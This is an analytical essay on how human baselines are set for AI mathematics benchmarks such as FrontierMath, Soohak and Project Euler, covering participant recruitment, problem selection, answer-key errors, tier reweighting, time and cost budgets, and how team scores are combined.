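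The true share of mathematicians who use AI is probably higher than 25%, because many people don't admit to it. *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that researchers at Peking University examined more than 75,000 research papers and found that only about one in 40 of those they suspected of using AI writing tools disclosed it. That ratio doesn't carry over to the 25% figure, because the study was about writing and wasn't specific to mathematics. Part of the sharp rise since April may also come from mathematicians becoming more willing to disclose what they were already doing.

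Mathematicians in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* most often mentioned using AI to learn techniques from unfamiliar parts of the subject. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, said that he would previously have had to read "a giant textbook for 500 pages" without knowing whether it applied to his work. A team without an expert in algebraic geometry needs this kind of help when it gets a problem in that field. The ban therefore hurts badly matched participants more than well matched ones, so the choice of participants matters more than it would in ordinary research.

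Breaking the rule also helps a team more than it used to. In Epoch's competition, a team that copied all of o4-mini's answers and added none of its own would have scored only slightly above average. On the Soohak problems, a team that copied from a model as good as Gemini-3-Pro would have had 48 correct answers, compared with team B's 30. One dishonest team could have raised the combined score from 40 problems to at least 48, and readers would have taken the result for a good human performance.

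An organiser can watch people in a shared room, lend them computers that block AI services, and log their searches. The organiser mostly has to trust participants who work alone on their own laptops. Trust may be enough for 25 people with no prize to win, but it is a weak safeguard for a test lasting several days, which is how long specialists may need to show what they can do.

A mathematician who has worked with AI every day for a year may do worse in an afternoon without it than they would have done before taking it up, and supervision can't fix this. An AI-free baseline is still the right comparison for the claim that a model is better than people, but it describes a way of working that is becoming less common, and its organisers should say so. A second group with full access to AI would show how much a mathematician still adds to the model.

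### What a report should disclose

In a 2025 position paper, Wei and co-authors argued that human baselines in AI evaluation need more rigour and fuller reporting, and they supplied a checklist. It covers the choice of people, the running of the test, the analysis and the write-up. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, includes a shorter list of the same kind. It asks for the number of participants, their qualifications and how the organiser recruited them, for the conditions and resources they had, and for their results along with any differences between the human test and the AI test. The two mathematics studies do fairly well on most of these points:

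| What to disclose | Epoch AI | Son and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | About forty, in eight teams | 25, in five teams |
| Qualifications | Entry rule and definition of an expert | Medals by team; no research fields for the PhD holders |
| Recruitment | Open sign-up, then selection | Invitation; no account of how they chose whom to invite |
| Conditions | One event, 4.5 hours | Nominal 4.5 hours; sessions varied in unspecified ways |
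| Resources | Internet and code, no generative AI | Any non-AI tools, including internet search |
| Human results | Team average, usual range and combined score | A score for each team and a combined score |
| Differences from the AI test | Notes that the combined score gives people several attempts | Notes that human hours and model tokens are not directly comparable |

Epoch's report describes recruitment and conditions better, while Son and colleagues' report is clearer about who was in which team. Son and colleagues report that Soohak's session conditions varied but not how, which is the worst gap in either report. Readers can't tell whether the variation helped the undergraduates or held back the researchers, so they can't correct for it. One more sentence about each team would have been enough. Son and colleagues do explain why they did not seek ethics board review: the participants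 solved mathematics problems for pay, and the test involved no deception and collected no sensitive data.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* also calls for a brief justification when the human score is neither a mean nor the same measure as the model's. This applies to Soohak's headline comparison, which compares the combined score of five teams with one attempt by each model. Son and colleagues justify combining the scores on the grounds that the benchmark is too broad for any single team to cover. This is reasonable, but it would be easier to judge if a team average appeared next to the combined score.

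Both studies are weaker on sampling, a central concern for Wei and co-authors. The scores can be generalised to mathematicians only if the participants resemble some wider group of them, and neither organiser drew participants from a defined group. Epoch relied largely on local volunteers, and many of the medals held by members of Soohak's teams come from South Korean competitions. These are sensible ways to recruit, but the scores strictly apply only to the people who took part.

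A list of qualifications also doesn't show whether participants were trained in each problem's field, which matters most for research-level mathematics. A report should state, for each problem, how many participants had graduate training in its field and how many of those solved it. This would add one column to the results table and reveal nothing about the secret problems beyond their subject. With that column, readers of the Soohak study could have seen whether the researchers had failed at problems in their own fields or had encountered hardly any.

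## Choosing the problems and extending the result to the whole benchmark

Mathematicians will rarely give more than a day to a test, so a human baseline usually covers only a sample of a benchmark's problems. Epoch used 23 of FrontierMath's 300 problems, and Son and colleagues used 79 from a collection of more than a thousand. The organiser has to choose the sample and then use the score on it to estimate how mathematicians would do on the problems nobody attempted.

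### Breadth

A language model encodes some knowledge of every branch of mathematics, which no person has, so people do worse by comparison as a test covers more fields, however well they reason.

Suppose a benchmark has ten fields of equal size, and a specialist solves 40% of the problems in her own field and 5% of the rest. She scores 8.5% overall. If a team of five specialists from different fields solves 40% of the problems in those fields and 5% of the rest, it scores 22.5%. If the organiser keeps only the problems from the team's own fields, the team scores 40%. A model that solves 30% of the problems in every field would beat this team on the whole benchmark but lose to it on the selected problems.

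Epoch chose problems to suit its participants, which was fair for comparing reasoning but would favour people in a test of knowledge.

Knowledge also matters when comparing models. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) pooled 127 runs of various models on Tiers 1 to 3. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the pool that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved. Epoch thought this was probably because some problems require adapting an obscure result, which is easier for a system that can look it up.

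Son and colleagues sampled from across their benchmark, so their teams faced the mix of subjects that contributors had submitted. Number theory, combinatorics and real analysis make up 45% of the full collection, which has only eight questions on partial differential equations and one on functional analysis. This mix probably suits former olympiad contestants better than many researchers. It also affects the models' scores, because the average accuracy of 18 models was 58% in number theory, 31% in combinatorics and 15% in the theory of rings and algebras. An organiser who replaced a few number theory problems with combinatorics problems could unintentionally lower a model's score.

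### Adversarial filtering

Many benchmark builders use adversarial filtering, keeping only the problems that chosen AI models failed. This stops the benchmark from becoming too easy within months, but it also lowers AI scores relative to human ones. For example, a model and a human team might each solve 30 of 100 problems, including 20 that both solve. If the organiser discards the 30 that the model solved, the team can still solve 10 of the remaining 70 (14%), and the model none. The team's score also falls, from 30%, because people and models find many of the same problems easy.

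For Soohak, Son and colleagues had a panel of models attempt every problem that came through their own submission system. A problem could enter the Challenge set only if it defeated all the large open models on the panel (models anyone can download and run), including gpt-oss-120B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. They chose not to filter against the best closed models, which would have made the set harder but smaller. On the finished set, gpt-oss-120B averaged 11% and Qwen3-235B 8%, while Gemini-3-Pro, a closed model, averaged 30%. Closed models also led on the easier problems, so part of the gap is real, but the filter probably widened it.

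The rule did not apply to 112 of the 340 Challenge problems. Son and colleagues bought these from another project, ScienceBench, and at least one model had already solved each of them, which favours the models. If the 30 Challenge problems in the human test were typical of the set, about 20 were chosen under the rule and about 10 came from ScienceBench.

The filter also seems to have let through many problems that small models can solve. A problem could enter the easier part of the collection only if small models, including Qwen3-8B, had failed it. Yet Qwen3-8B later solved 61% of the problems in that part at least once in three attempts. Some of this will be luck, because a model that fails a problem once may solve it the next time. But 61% seems too high for luck alone, and the model may have had less computing time during the filtering. Son and colleagues don't explain the difference.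 Anyone who publishes a filtered benchmark should give the filter's settings as well as the names of the models.

The filter probably matters less for the comparison between Gemini-3-Pro and the five human teams, because the published rule names only open models. It still disadvantages Gemini somewhat, since models tend to fail on the same problems. Epoch AI sorted its FrontierMath runs into six groups by model or source, and 140 of the 165 problems solved in any group were solved in at least two. The filter is therefore unlikely to explain Gemini's lead over the teams' combined score.

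### Right answers without proofs

Both human tests marked only final answers. Mathematicians who guess work out small cases, look for a pattern and trust it. According to Epoch AI, random guessing would score approximately 0% on FrontierMath because its answers are guessproof, but that estimate does not cover this kind of guessing.

A final-answer test gives full marks for a correct answer, whether or not the solver knows why it is right. In one well-known puzzle, every pair of 20 points on a circle is joined by a straight line, no three lines cross at the same point inside, and the solver has to find how many regions the lines divide the disc into. With one, two, three, four and five points there are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, so a careless solver assumes that the number keeps doubling and answers 524,288. A more careful solver has a computer count the regions for up to ten points, finds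 that a polynomial of degree four fits every count, and uses it to get the correct answer, 5,036. Another solver, who proves the formula and so knows why the answer is right, also gets 5,036.

The models that mathematicians have watched often work like the solver with the polynomial. One reader in the study by Ho and colleagues called o3-mini-high a "vibes-based inductive reasoner" that finds easy experiments to help it understand a problem. People do this too, especially when they have laptops and a deadline. Son and colleagues noticed that the undergraduate teams that used computational tools more tended to do better. They don't report how many answers the teams had proved.

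*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum essay from early 2025, argues more broadly that creative problems with numerical answers are surprisingly hard to write. Its author, a former olympiad silver medallist who had helped select problems for final-answer contests, says that the main idea in such contests is usually obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar problems, and that the difficulty lies in calculating correctly. As evidence, the essay cites o3-mini-high, which had scored 32% on FrontierMath in OpenAI's tests but could not, as far as the author knew, solve a single recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs. A FrontierMath contributor replied that the problems "vary greatly in guessability" because some problem writers had taken the requirement for guessproof answers more seriously than others.

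After hearing from Glazer, the author acknowledged a weakness in the evidence: OpenAI had given the model far more reasoning time than ordinary users could get. The evidence is also out of date, since Son and colleagues note that frontier models have reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad. But the objection still holds, because a score on final answers is weak evidence about the ability to prove things, which is most of what a doctorate in mathematics trains.

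This objection applies less to the comparison between people and models, since both get credit for unproved answers. But the comparison becomes unfair if one side is more willing to submit them. A researcher trained not to trust unproved patterns may leave a problem blank when a model would answer it, and neither test seems to have penalised wrong answers. An organiser could check for this by asking for a short justification with each answer. Epoch's eight teams gave about 35 correct answers in total, so one mathematician could read the justifications for them in a day or two.

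### Faulty problems

A solver can also be right and get no credit because the answer key or the problem is wrong. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In October 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% but assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. In June, it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

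Epoch AI lists the changes by tier but doesn't mention the 2025 competition, and there is no known regrading of the teams' answers. The figure of about ten faulty problems among the 23 is therefore an estimate. It assumes a random draw, which would usually contain between five and fourteen faulty problems. But Epoch did not choose the 23 at random, and problems with modest prerequisites may be easier to check and so contain fewer errors.

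Whether Epoch AI could still correct the human result depends on the type of error. Epoch describes two cases from January 2026. In one Tier 4 problem, the grading program was faulty, so Epoch regraded the models' existing answers. In another, the problem statement was wrong, so Epoch had to rerun the models on the corrected problem. If Epoch kept the human teams' answers, it can regrade them against corrected keys, but it can't repeat the March 2025 afternoon session with the same forty people to test a corrected problem.

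A faulty problem statement may also put people at a greater disadvantage than models. Soohak includes 99 ill-posed questions, which were not part of the human test and which Son and colleagues took from submissions they had rejected as flawed. The right response is to explain what is wrong with the question. Every model averaged below 50% on these, since models often give a confident answer anyway. A mathematician who notices that a question makes no sense may spend half an hour checking, which leaves less time for the other problems, and gets no credit for noticing. People do miss such faults, however. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that its author needed five minutes to see that the first of FrontierMath's public sample problems made no sense as written. The problem had been online for four months, and apparently nobody else had reported the fault.

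The errors also change how to interpret an unsolved problem. From its pooled runs, Epoch AI estimated that the models of late 2025 would solve at most about 70% of Tiers 1 to 3, however many times it ran them. Of the remaining 30%, it attributed 10 percentage points to errors and concluded that the other 20 were probably problems that were too hard. If about a third of the problems had fatal errors, most of those that seemed too hard may have been flawed.

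Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that correcting the benchmark raised the models' scores but left them in broadly the same order. The effect could be large. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro on the uncorrected Tiers 1 to 3. If a third of those problems were impossible to get right as marked, the model solved three quarters of the others. A model's score on the corrected set therefore shouldn't be compared with the human score from 2025, because the people didn't benefit from the corrections.

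Soohak may have fewer errors. An outside organisation flagged about 5% of a random sample, and Son and colleagues treat that as an upper limit because some of the flags came from misunderstandings. At that rate, about four of the 79 problems in the human test would have errors. But Epoch's first estimate was also below 10%, and Son and colleagues say that independent solutions are often too difficult to obtain for the hardest problems, where errors are easiest to miss.

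### Reweighting by tier

The competition's problems were harder, by tier, than FrontierMath as a whole. Tier 3 supplied 70% of them but only 40% of the full benchmark. Epoch AI therefore adjusted the scores. It took the share of problems solved in each tier and weighted it by that tier's share of the benchmark:

adjusted score = 20% × (share of Tier 1 solved) + 40% × (share of Tier 2 solved) + 40% × (share of Tier 3 solved)

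The competition had only three Tier 2 problems, so each of them counts for a great deal:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the competition | 4 | 3 | 16 | |
| Weight in the full benchmark | 20% | 40% | 40% | |
| Points added by each solved problem | 5 | 13.3 | 2.5 | |
| Solved by at least one team | 4 | 2 | 2 | 52% |
| Solved by o4-mini | 1 | 2 | 2 | 37% |

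The last two rows are reconstructed from Epoch's totals and adjusted scores. For o4-mini, no other way of dividing five solved problems among the tiers gives 37%. For the teams, no other division of eight both gives 52% and includes the five that o4-mini solved. The teams' combined score is 4 × 5 + 2 × 13.3 + 2 × 2.5, or 51.7%, and o4-mini's is 5 + 2 × 13.3 + 2 × 2.5, or 36.7%.

If the reconstruction is right, the three problems that the teams solved and o4-mini missed were all in Tier 1, the easiest tier. The teams together had no advantage over o4-mini on the harder problems. In Tier 3, the teams together and o4-mini solved the same two of the sixteen problems.

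The average team solved 4.4 problems and had an adjusted score of about 30%. Several ways of dividing those problems among the tiers would produce that score. For example, an average of 2.4 problems in Tier 1, 1.2 in Tier 2 and 0.8 in Tier 3 gives 12 + 16 + 2 = 30. In every division that fits, Tier 2 contributes roughly 13 to 21 of the 30 points, so the bottom of Epoch's range depends heavily on how the teams did on the three Tier 2 problems.

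Epoch had also run o4-mini on the full benchmark, which provides a check on the adjustment. The model's adjusted competition score was 37%, but it scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch reported this discrepancy and doubted that the adjustment was "really any good". It suggested that the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems may have been easier than others in those tiers. This is plausible because Epoch had chosen problems that require only modest background, whereas the weighting assumes that the problems in each tier are typical of it. Luck could also have contributed. If o4-mini had a 19% chance of solving each of the 23 problems, it would get an adjusted score of 37% or more about 7% of the time.

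The discrepancy also affects the comparison between humans and models. On the competition's problems, o4-mini beat the average team by 22% to 19%, and it still leads after the adjustment, by 37% to 30%. But Epoch compared its adjusted human range of 30% to 50% with models' actual scores on the full benchmark, which puts o4-mini, at 19%, well behind people. The order reverses because only the human scores in this comparison were adjusted. If the adjustment inflated the human scores in the same proportion as the model's, the human range would be about 15% to 27%, and o4-mini would fall inside it.

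That lower range is no more reliable than Epoch's, because the proportion might well differ for people. Their scores would fall more than a model's outside the four fields that the organisers had chosen to suit them.

Epoch also changed the weights of the three tiers, which it had previously announced as 25%, 50% and 25% based on an earlier version of the benchmark. With those weights, the teams' combined score would be about 61% instead of 52% for the same answers.

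### Sampling error and the range of 30% to 50%

Even without any adjustment, a score based on 23 problems is imprecise. If the problems were a random sample from a large pool, o4-mini's five correct answers would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 42% for its true score. For the teams' combined eight, the interval would be about 19% to 55%. The comparison between people and the model is somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest, because both attempted the same problems, so an unusually hard selection would have lowered both scores.

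Reweighting makes the scores less precise. The standard error of o4-mini's score rises from about 9 percentage points to about 12, because 40% of the adjusted score depends on the three Tier 2 problems. The teams together solved two of these. If they had solved only one, their combined score would have been 38%, and if they had solved all three it would have been 65%. An organiser who wants to extend a result to the whole benchmark should choose problems from each tier in the same proportions as the benchmark. For 23 problems, that would mean about five from Tier 1 and nine from each of the other two tiers, and each Tier 2 problem would add 4.4 points instead of 13.3. This would leave fewer research-level problems, so an organiser who cares mainly about those can keep them and publish a separate score for each tier.

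Epoch's range of 30% to 50% doesn't allow for any of this. Its two ends come from two ways of scoring the same eight teams, so it is not a confidence interval, and the true figure could easily lie outside it. The range suggests that mixed teams with an afternoon would have solved less than half of FrontierMath as it stood in early 2025, provided the problems suited them as well as the competition's did, but it is too rough to show whether a model that scores 35% or 45% on the full benchmark is better than those teams. Running a later model on the same 23 problems, after correcting the faulty ones and re-marking the teams' answers with the new keys, would give a more reliable comparison. Epoch would have to leave out any problem whose wording it had changed substantively, which might leave fewer than twenty.

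## Setting the time budget

Both human tests lasted 4.5 hours, the same as an exam session at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad contestants have three problems per session, while Epoch's teams had 23 and the Soohak teams had 79. Because the teams had so little time per problem, their scores depend heavily on the time limit.

### Minutes per problem

| Test | Problems in 4.5 hours | Clock time per problem | Person-time per problem |
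|---|---|---|---|
| One olympiad session (one person) | 3 | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |
| FrontierMath competition (teams of 4 or 5) | 23 | 11.7 minutes | 47 to 59 minutes |
| Soohak (teams of 5) | 79 | 3.4 minutes | 17 minutes |

A team that works on every problem together has only the clock time for each. If the members work on different problems instead, each problem can get the full person-time, but from only one person.

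Teams can also skip problems. Soohak's best team attempted 38 of the 79, an average of 36 person-minutes each, and the runner-up attempted 44, an average of 31. The teams may have judged some of the others too hard to solve, but they left so many that another hour would probably have raised both scores.

Participants who replied to Epoch AI's survey after the competition had spent about 40 minutes on average on their favourite problem. Favourite problems are probably ones that went well, so this figure probably makes the 4.5-hour limit look too generous. At that pace, four people working separately could get through 27 problems in the time allowed. The average team got 4.4 correct answers in 18 to 22.5 person-hours. That is one for every four to five person-hours, including time spent on problems the team failed to solve. Soohak's best team needed only 45 person-minutes per correct answer,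 presumably because many of Soohak's problems were easier.

o4-mini took about 5 to 20 minutes per problem. If it had worked through the 23 problems one after another, it would have needed between two and eight hours, which is roughly the length of the competition. But a tester can also run all 23 at once and have the answers in about 20 minutes.

### The problem writers' estimates

Epoch AI estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist "multiple hours." If it takes five, the competition's 23 problems would have required 115 person-hours, five to six times what a team had.

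Epoch also rates each problem on three scales, which Glazer explained in posts quoted in *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*, an essay about OpenAI's o3. *Background* is the knowledge a solver needs, from advanced high-school mathematics up to research level. *Creativity* is the number of hours an expert would need to identify the key ideas. *Execution* is the number of hours it would then take to compute the answer.

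Suppose a problem is rated at three hours for creativity and two for execution. One expert can't finish it in 4.5 hours, but a team might, because one member can write a program while another checks small cases. However, five people looking for an idea won't necessarily find it five times as fast. The ratings are for experts, so they don't include the time a participant without the background would need to learn it.

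The olympiad's time limit works because of the kind of problem it sets. The olympiad coach Evan Chen, who blogs as vEnhance, points out that an olympiad problem should demand creativity but little specialised knowledge or implementation, since contestants have only pencil and paper. FrontierMath problems also demand creativity, but they require a lot of specialised knowledge and implementation as well. A 4.5-hour session therefore suits FrontierMath badly, regardless of the number of problems, because participants must also do much of the work that an olympiad leaves out.

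The ratings are also imperfect because they describe the route the problem's author had in mind. A problem rated at ten hours may take minutes for someone who spots a pattern and trusts it. Glazer reported that most of the early models' "solutions" to Tier 3 problems came from heuristic shortcuts. An organiser can still use the ratings to set a first time limit, such as one long enough for an expert to finish most of the chosen problems, and then compare the ratings with the times successful participants needed.

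### How scores rise with time

A score after 4.5 hours measures performance at only one time limit. If people and models improve at different rates with more time, the choice of limit can determine which of them scores higher.

The best-known example is RE-Bench, which the research nonprofit METR published in 2024. It consists of seven tasks in machine-learning research, and 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at them. With a total of two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. But the 32 hours were spread over several attempts, so the result doesn't show what one expert would achieve in four working days.

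*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later METR study that reused six of the tasks, adds that the experts had access to AI tools and that this may have raised their scores. Some of the experts' improvement when given more time may therefore have come from AI.

Epoch AI cited work of this kind to support its caveat that more time might have helped its teams. A commenter in the forum discussion *O3 scores higher on FrontierMath than the top graduate students* had made a similar guess about mathematics, arguing that people's progress compounds over the hours they put in while o3's does not.

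The guess is plausible, but RE-Bench is weak evidence for it. Its tasks are scored on a continuous scale, so an expert who slightly improves a program in the sixth hour gets credit for it. On a final-answer problem, someone who has found two of the three necessary ideas after six hours gets nothing. A person's score on a single hard problem might stay at zero all day and then jump. No one seems to have published a curve of score against time for people working on research-level mathematics, so it is unclear how quickly the teams' scores were still rising when Epoch's time limit ended.

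### Whether models still level off

The agents in RE-Bench date from 2024. More recent evidence suggests that models can now make use of much larger budgets.

Son and colleagues gave each model 16,384 tokens per Soohak problem by default, then tried two open models with a limit five times as high. On the Challenge set of 340 problems, Qwen3-235B's pass@3 rose from 15.0% to 22.4%, or 25 more problems, and gpt-oss-120B's rose from 26.5% to 29.7%, or 11 more. Son and colleagues correctly conclude that the scores had not levelled off, but two limits are too few to show how fast the gains are shrinking. gpt-oss-120B had gained more (27 problems) when they switched it from medium to high reasoning effort without raising the token limit than it did from the higher limit.

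If the default limit also applied in the comparison with the human teams, the models were short of time too. More time would probably have raised both scores, but it is unclear which would have risen more.

The longest recorded runs come from Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 unsolved conjectures. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took between 5 and 84 hours of working time on its successful attempts, so the best models can now produce results long after the first few hours. But the returns diminish. One run over all the conjectures cost roughly $20,000 and settled two of them, while all attempts together cost over $220,000 and settled five. Many of those attempts were ad hoc, with different budgets and set-ups, and Adamczewski and Bloom call for a systematic study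 of how results grow with spending.

The assumption that models stop improving after a few hours is therefore out of date. Finding out whether specialists improve faster than models over several days would require timing both on the same problems.

### Timing people instead of stopping them

An organiser can also do without a fixed limit and measure how long people take. METR uses this approach to calculate a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. There are three steps:

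1. Qualified people work on each problem until they solve it, and their typical time becomes the problem's length.
2. The tester runs the model several times on each problem and records how often it succeeds.
3. The tester fits a curve to the results, in which the model's chance of success falls as problems get longer.

The usual curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time for the problem, *h* is the horizon, and β controls how sharply the chance falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half. For a model with a horizon of 4.3 hours and a β of 1.2, the formula gives a 93% chance on a problem that takes people half an hour, and 27% on one that takes them ten hours.

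A four-hour horizon describes which problems a model can do, in units that people understand. It doesn't mean that the model works for four hours. It also doesn't mean that the model equals a person who has four hours, because the formula doesn't include that person's chance of failing.

The method also works poorly for problems that people give up on. If the tester records only successful attempts, a problem that one person solves in three hours and nine others abandon is assigned a length of three hours, which is far too short. A problem that nobody solves has no length. Nobody solved 15 of the 23 problems in Epoch's competition, so a time-horizon study of FrontierMath would need much longer sessions or better-matched specialists.

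### The Project Euler study

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) applied the method to mathematics without recruiting anyone. The Project Euler website publishes problems that combine mathematics with programming, each with a single numerical answer. It records how long after publication each registered user first submits the right answer, and it displays the fastest times. Holmes and Schmitt compared these times with 3,840 attempts by AI models on 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026.

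The site's clock starts when a problem is published, so a solver's recorded time may include time before they started working on it. To limit this error, Holmes and Schmitt took the geometric mean of the five fastest solvers' times for each problem, since those solvers had probably started soon after publication. On this baseline, the three strongest models had 50% horizons of 4.3 hours (GPT-5.4), 3.4 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) and 2.6 hours (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview).

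Using the five fastest solvers makes the human times too short. These solvers come from a large crowd of volunteers and can differ from problem to problem, so they may include people who happen to know the right trick. A fixed panel of five strong solvers would take longer on average, which would make the models' horizons longer. Some of the fastest solvers may also have used AI, which would shorten the recorded times further.

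Holmes and Schmitt show how much this matters by recalculating the horizons with other numbers of solvers:

| Human time based on | Average human time | GPT-5.4's horizon | Claude Opus 4.6's horizon | Gemini 3.1 Pro's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fastest solver | 0.26 hours | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| The fastest 5 | 0.43 hours | 4.3 hours | 3.4 hours | 2.6 hours |
| The fastest 10 | 0.62 hours | 7.2 hours | 4.3 hours | 4.0 hours |
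| The fastest 20 | 1.05 hours | 17.9 hours | 8.4 hours | 9.2 hours |
| The fastest 50 | 3.25 hours | 107 hours | 37.5 hours | 44.9 hours |

The rows use the same model answers and differ only in the human baseline, yet GPT-5.4's horizon grows by a factor of 40. Gemini also overtakes Claude once the baseline includes 20 solvers. The lower rows have the opposite bias from the upper ones, because they include people who started late. Anyone who quotes a time horizon for mathematics should therefore state which solvers' times it is based on.

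The horizons are also imprecise for a given baseline. The fastest five took longer than the top models' horizons on only three or four of the 50 problems, and the 90% interval for GPT-5.4 runs from 2.7 to 10.1 hours. Holmes and Schmitt estimate that the best horizon doubled about every 75 days over roughly a year, but this estimate is based on seven models, and the rate probably depends on the baseline too.

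The same data provide a test of whether models fall behind as problems get longer. Gowers had suggested that they would, because people are better at ruling out hopeless approaches. Holmes and Schmitt expressed this as

model's effort = *a* × (human time)^*b*

with effort measured in tokens per correct answer. If *b* is greater than 1, the model loses ground on longer problems. They found that *b* was below 1 for 20 of 25 model set-ups. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.64, so a problem that takes people ten times as long costs the model only about 4.4 times as many tokens.

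This counts against Gowers's suggestion, but less strongly than it seems to. The calculation covers only problems that a model solved in at least half its attempts, so it leaves out the hardest ones. Programming may also account for part of the result. In Holmes and Schmitt's example, a person thinks for 30 minutes and programs for two hours, while a model thinks for 45 minutes and programs for 15. The model finishes far sooner even though it is slower at the mathematics. In FrontierMath's terms, it would be ahead on execution and behind on creativity, but a single time for the whole problem would not show this.

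### Hours, tokens and dollars

To compare humans and models directly under a fixed time limit, their budgets must be equal in some sense. The obvious unit, clock time, is imperfect because a model's speed depends on its hardware and on how many copies run at once.

Tokens avoid that problem, and most benchmarks use them to limit models. But a token limit has no obvious equivalent in human hours, and token limits are not always comparable with one another. Epoch AI's million-token limit on FrontierMath includes the text a model reads, and the model must submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens. For its collection of open problems, Epoch AI also allows a million tokens but counts only what the model writes. Holmes and Schmitt warn that AI companies don't count tokens in a fully standard way either.

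Money is the only one of these units that measures the cost of both people and models. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives each model one attempt at each conjecture and stops it after $300 or 72 hours, whichever comes first. $300 would buy about four hours of a participant's time at the rate Son and colleagues paid, and nine hours at the rate of Epoch's honorarium. GPT-6 Astra could work for about 20 hours on $300, and all of its unsuccessful attempts ended at the spending limit rather than the time limit.

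Dollar limits are hard to apply when a model's prices are not yet known. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom calculated its costs using those of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's prices turned out to be about twice as high, and attempts that had apparently stopped at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and removed one solution that had cost $405, but they could not correct for any effect on Astra's planning. Its budget display showed about $140 remaining when it had already spent $300, and it might have worked differently with the correct figure.

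*LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* estimates that the cost of running language models falls about tenfold a year. If that continues, a $300 limit will buy ten times as much work from the same model next year, but no more of a mathematician's time. The model's score may then rise even though the model hasn't improved.

Equal budgets may also cover different amounts of work. The $300 covers writing the proof in Lean, which mathematicians rarely do. In an extreme case cited by Epoch AI, formalising an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model took 1.2 million lines of Lean. A human team with $300 to spend on an ordinary written proof would have a much easier task.

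No conversion between these units is right for every purpose. An employer deciding whether to hire a mathematician or pay for a model should compare costs. Someone who wants to know the best each can do should give both more time until their scores stop rising or the budget runs out. Every report should give the person-hours and pay for the people, and the tokens, running time and cost for the model, so that readers can make their own comparison.

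### The same clock under different conditions

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved five of the six problems at that year's olympiad, enough for a gold medal. According to the announcement, quoted by Willison, the model followed the contestants' rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet. The time limit was the same, but the total working time may not have been, since a company can run many copies of a model at once. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that the olympiad's president said the organisers could not validate the methods behind such results, including the amount of computing used.

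The same article reports that Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist and former olympiad gold medalist, said that what AI can do depends on the testing methodology. Tao imagined changes to the human contest. The students might have several days for each problem, or use textbooks, computer algebra and the internet. They might work as a team and let their leader submit only the best attempt. The solutions would still be the students' own, but a team that could not win a bronze medal under the normal rules might win gold.

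His argument applies equally to human baselines. Unlike olympiad contestants, Epoch's teams had the internet, computers and each other, but they had far less time per problem. Changing any of these conditions would have changed the average team's score of 19%, probably by more than the three percentage points between it and o4-mini's score.

### Publishing scores at several time points

The simplest improvement is to record when each team submits each answer and to publish the score at several points, for example after 30 minutes, one hour, two hours and 4.5 hours. This requires no extra participants or problems. If the score barely rose after the second hour, a longer session would probably not have helped much. If the teams were still solving problems in the last half hour, the final score underestimates what they could do with more time.

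A person's intermediate score two hours into an eight-hour session may be lower than it would have been under a two-hour limit, because people who know they have eight hours may start with a hard problem and leave the easy ones until later. Models that can see their remaining budget may do the same, but the tester can run them separately with each limit. For people, the rigorous solution is to assign them at random to shorter or longer sessions, which requires more participants. Giving each person one problem at a time needs fewer participants and leaves them no order to choose.

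Research-level problems also need later time points. Daniel Litt, a mathematician whom Willison (2025) quotes, contrasts the average of 1.5 hours olympiad contestants have per problem with the months or years that good research takes. No organiser can pay for years of work, but two working days per problem is realistic. At Soohak's rate of pay, 16 hours of a specialist's time would cost about $1,200, and having three specialists work on each of 20 problems would cost about $73,000. That is close to the $70,000 grant behind Epoch's competition, although experienced researchers might want higher pay.

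The organiser could score both the model and the specialists at one, two, four, eight and sixteen hours, and then report, for example, that the model was ahead up to four hours but behind at sixteen, or that it was ahead throughout.

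## Setting the team size and combining team scores

Three specialists working together for sixteen hours will probably solve more problems than one specialist working alone for the same time, so an organiser has to decide how many people to put in a team and how long to give them. With several teams, the organiser must also combine their results into one score. In Epoch's competition, the human score was either 19% or 35%, depending on how the results were combined.

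### The simplest model of a team

Suppose a team solves a problem whenever at least one member could have solved it alone. If each of *n* members has a chance *p* of solving it, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so

team's chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

When *p* is 10%, a team of three has a 27% chance of finding the answer and a team of five has a 41% chance. Discussion adds nothing in this model, so the larger team does better only because it has more people who might find the answer.

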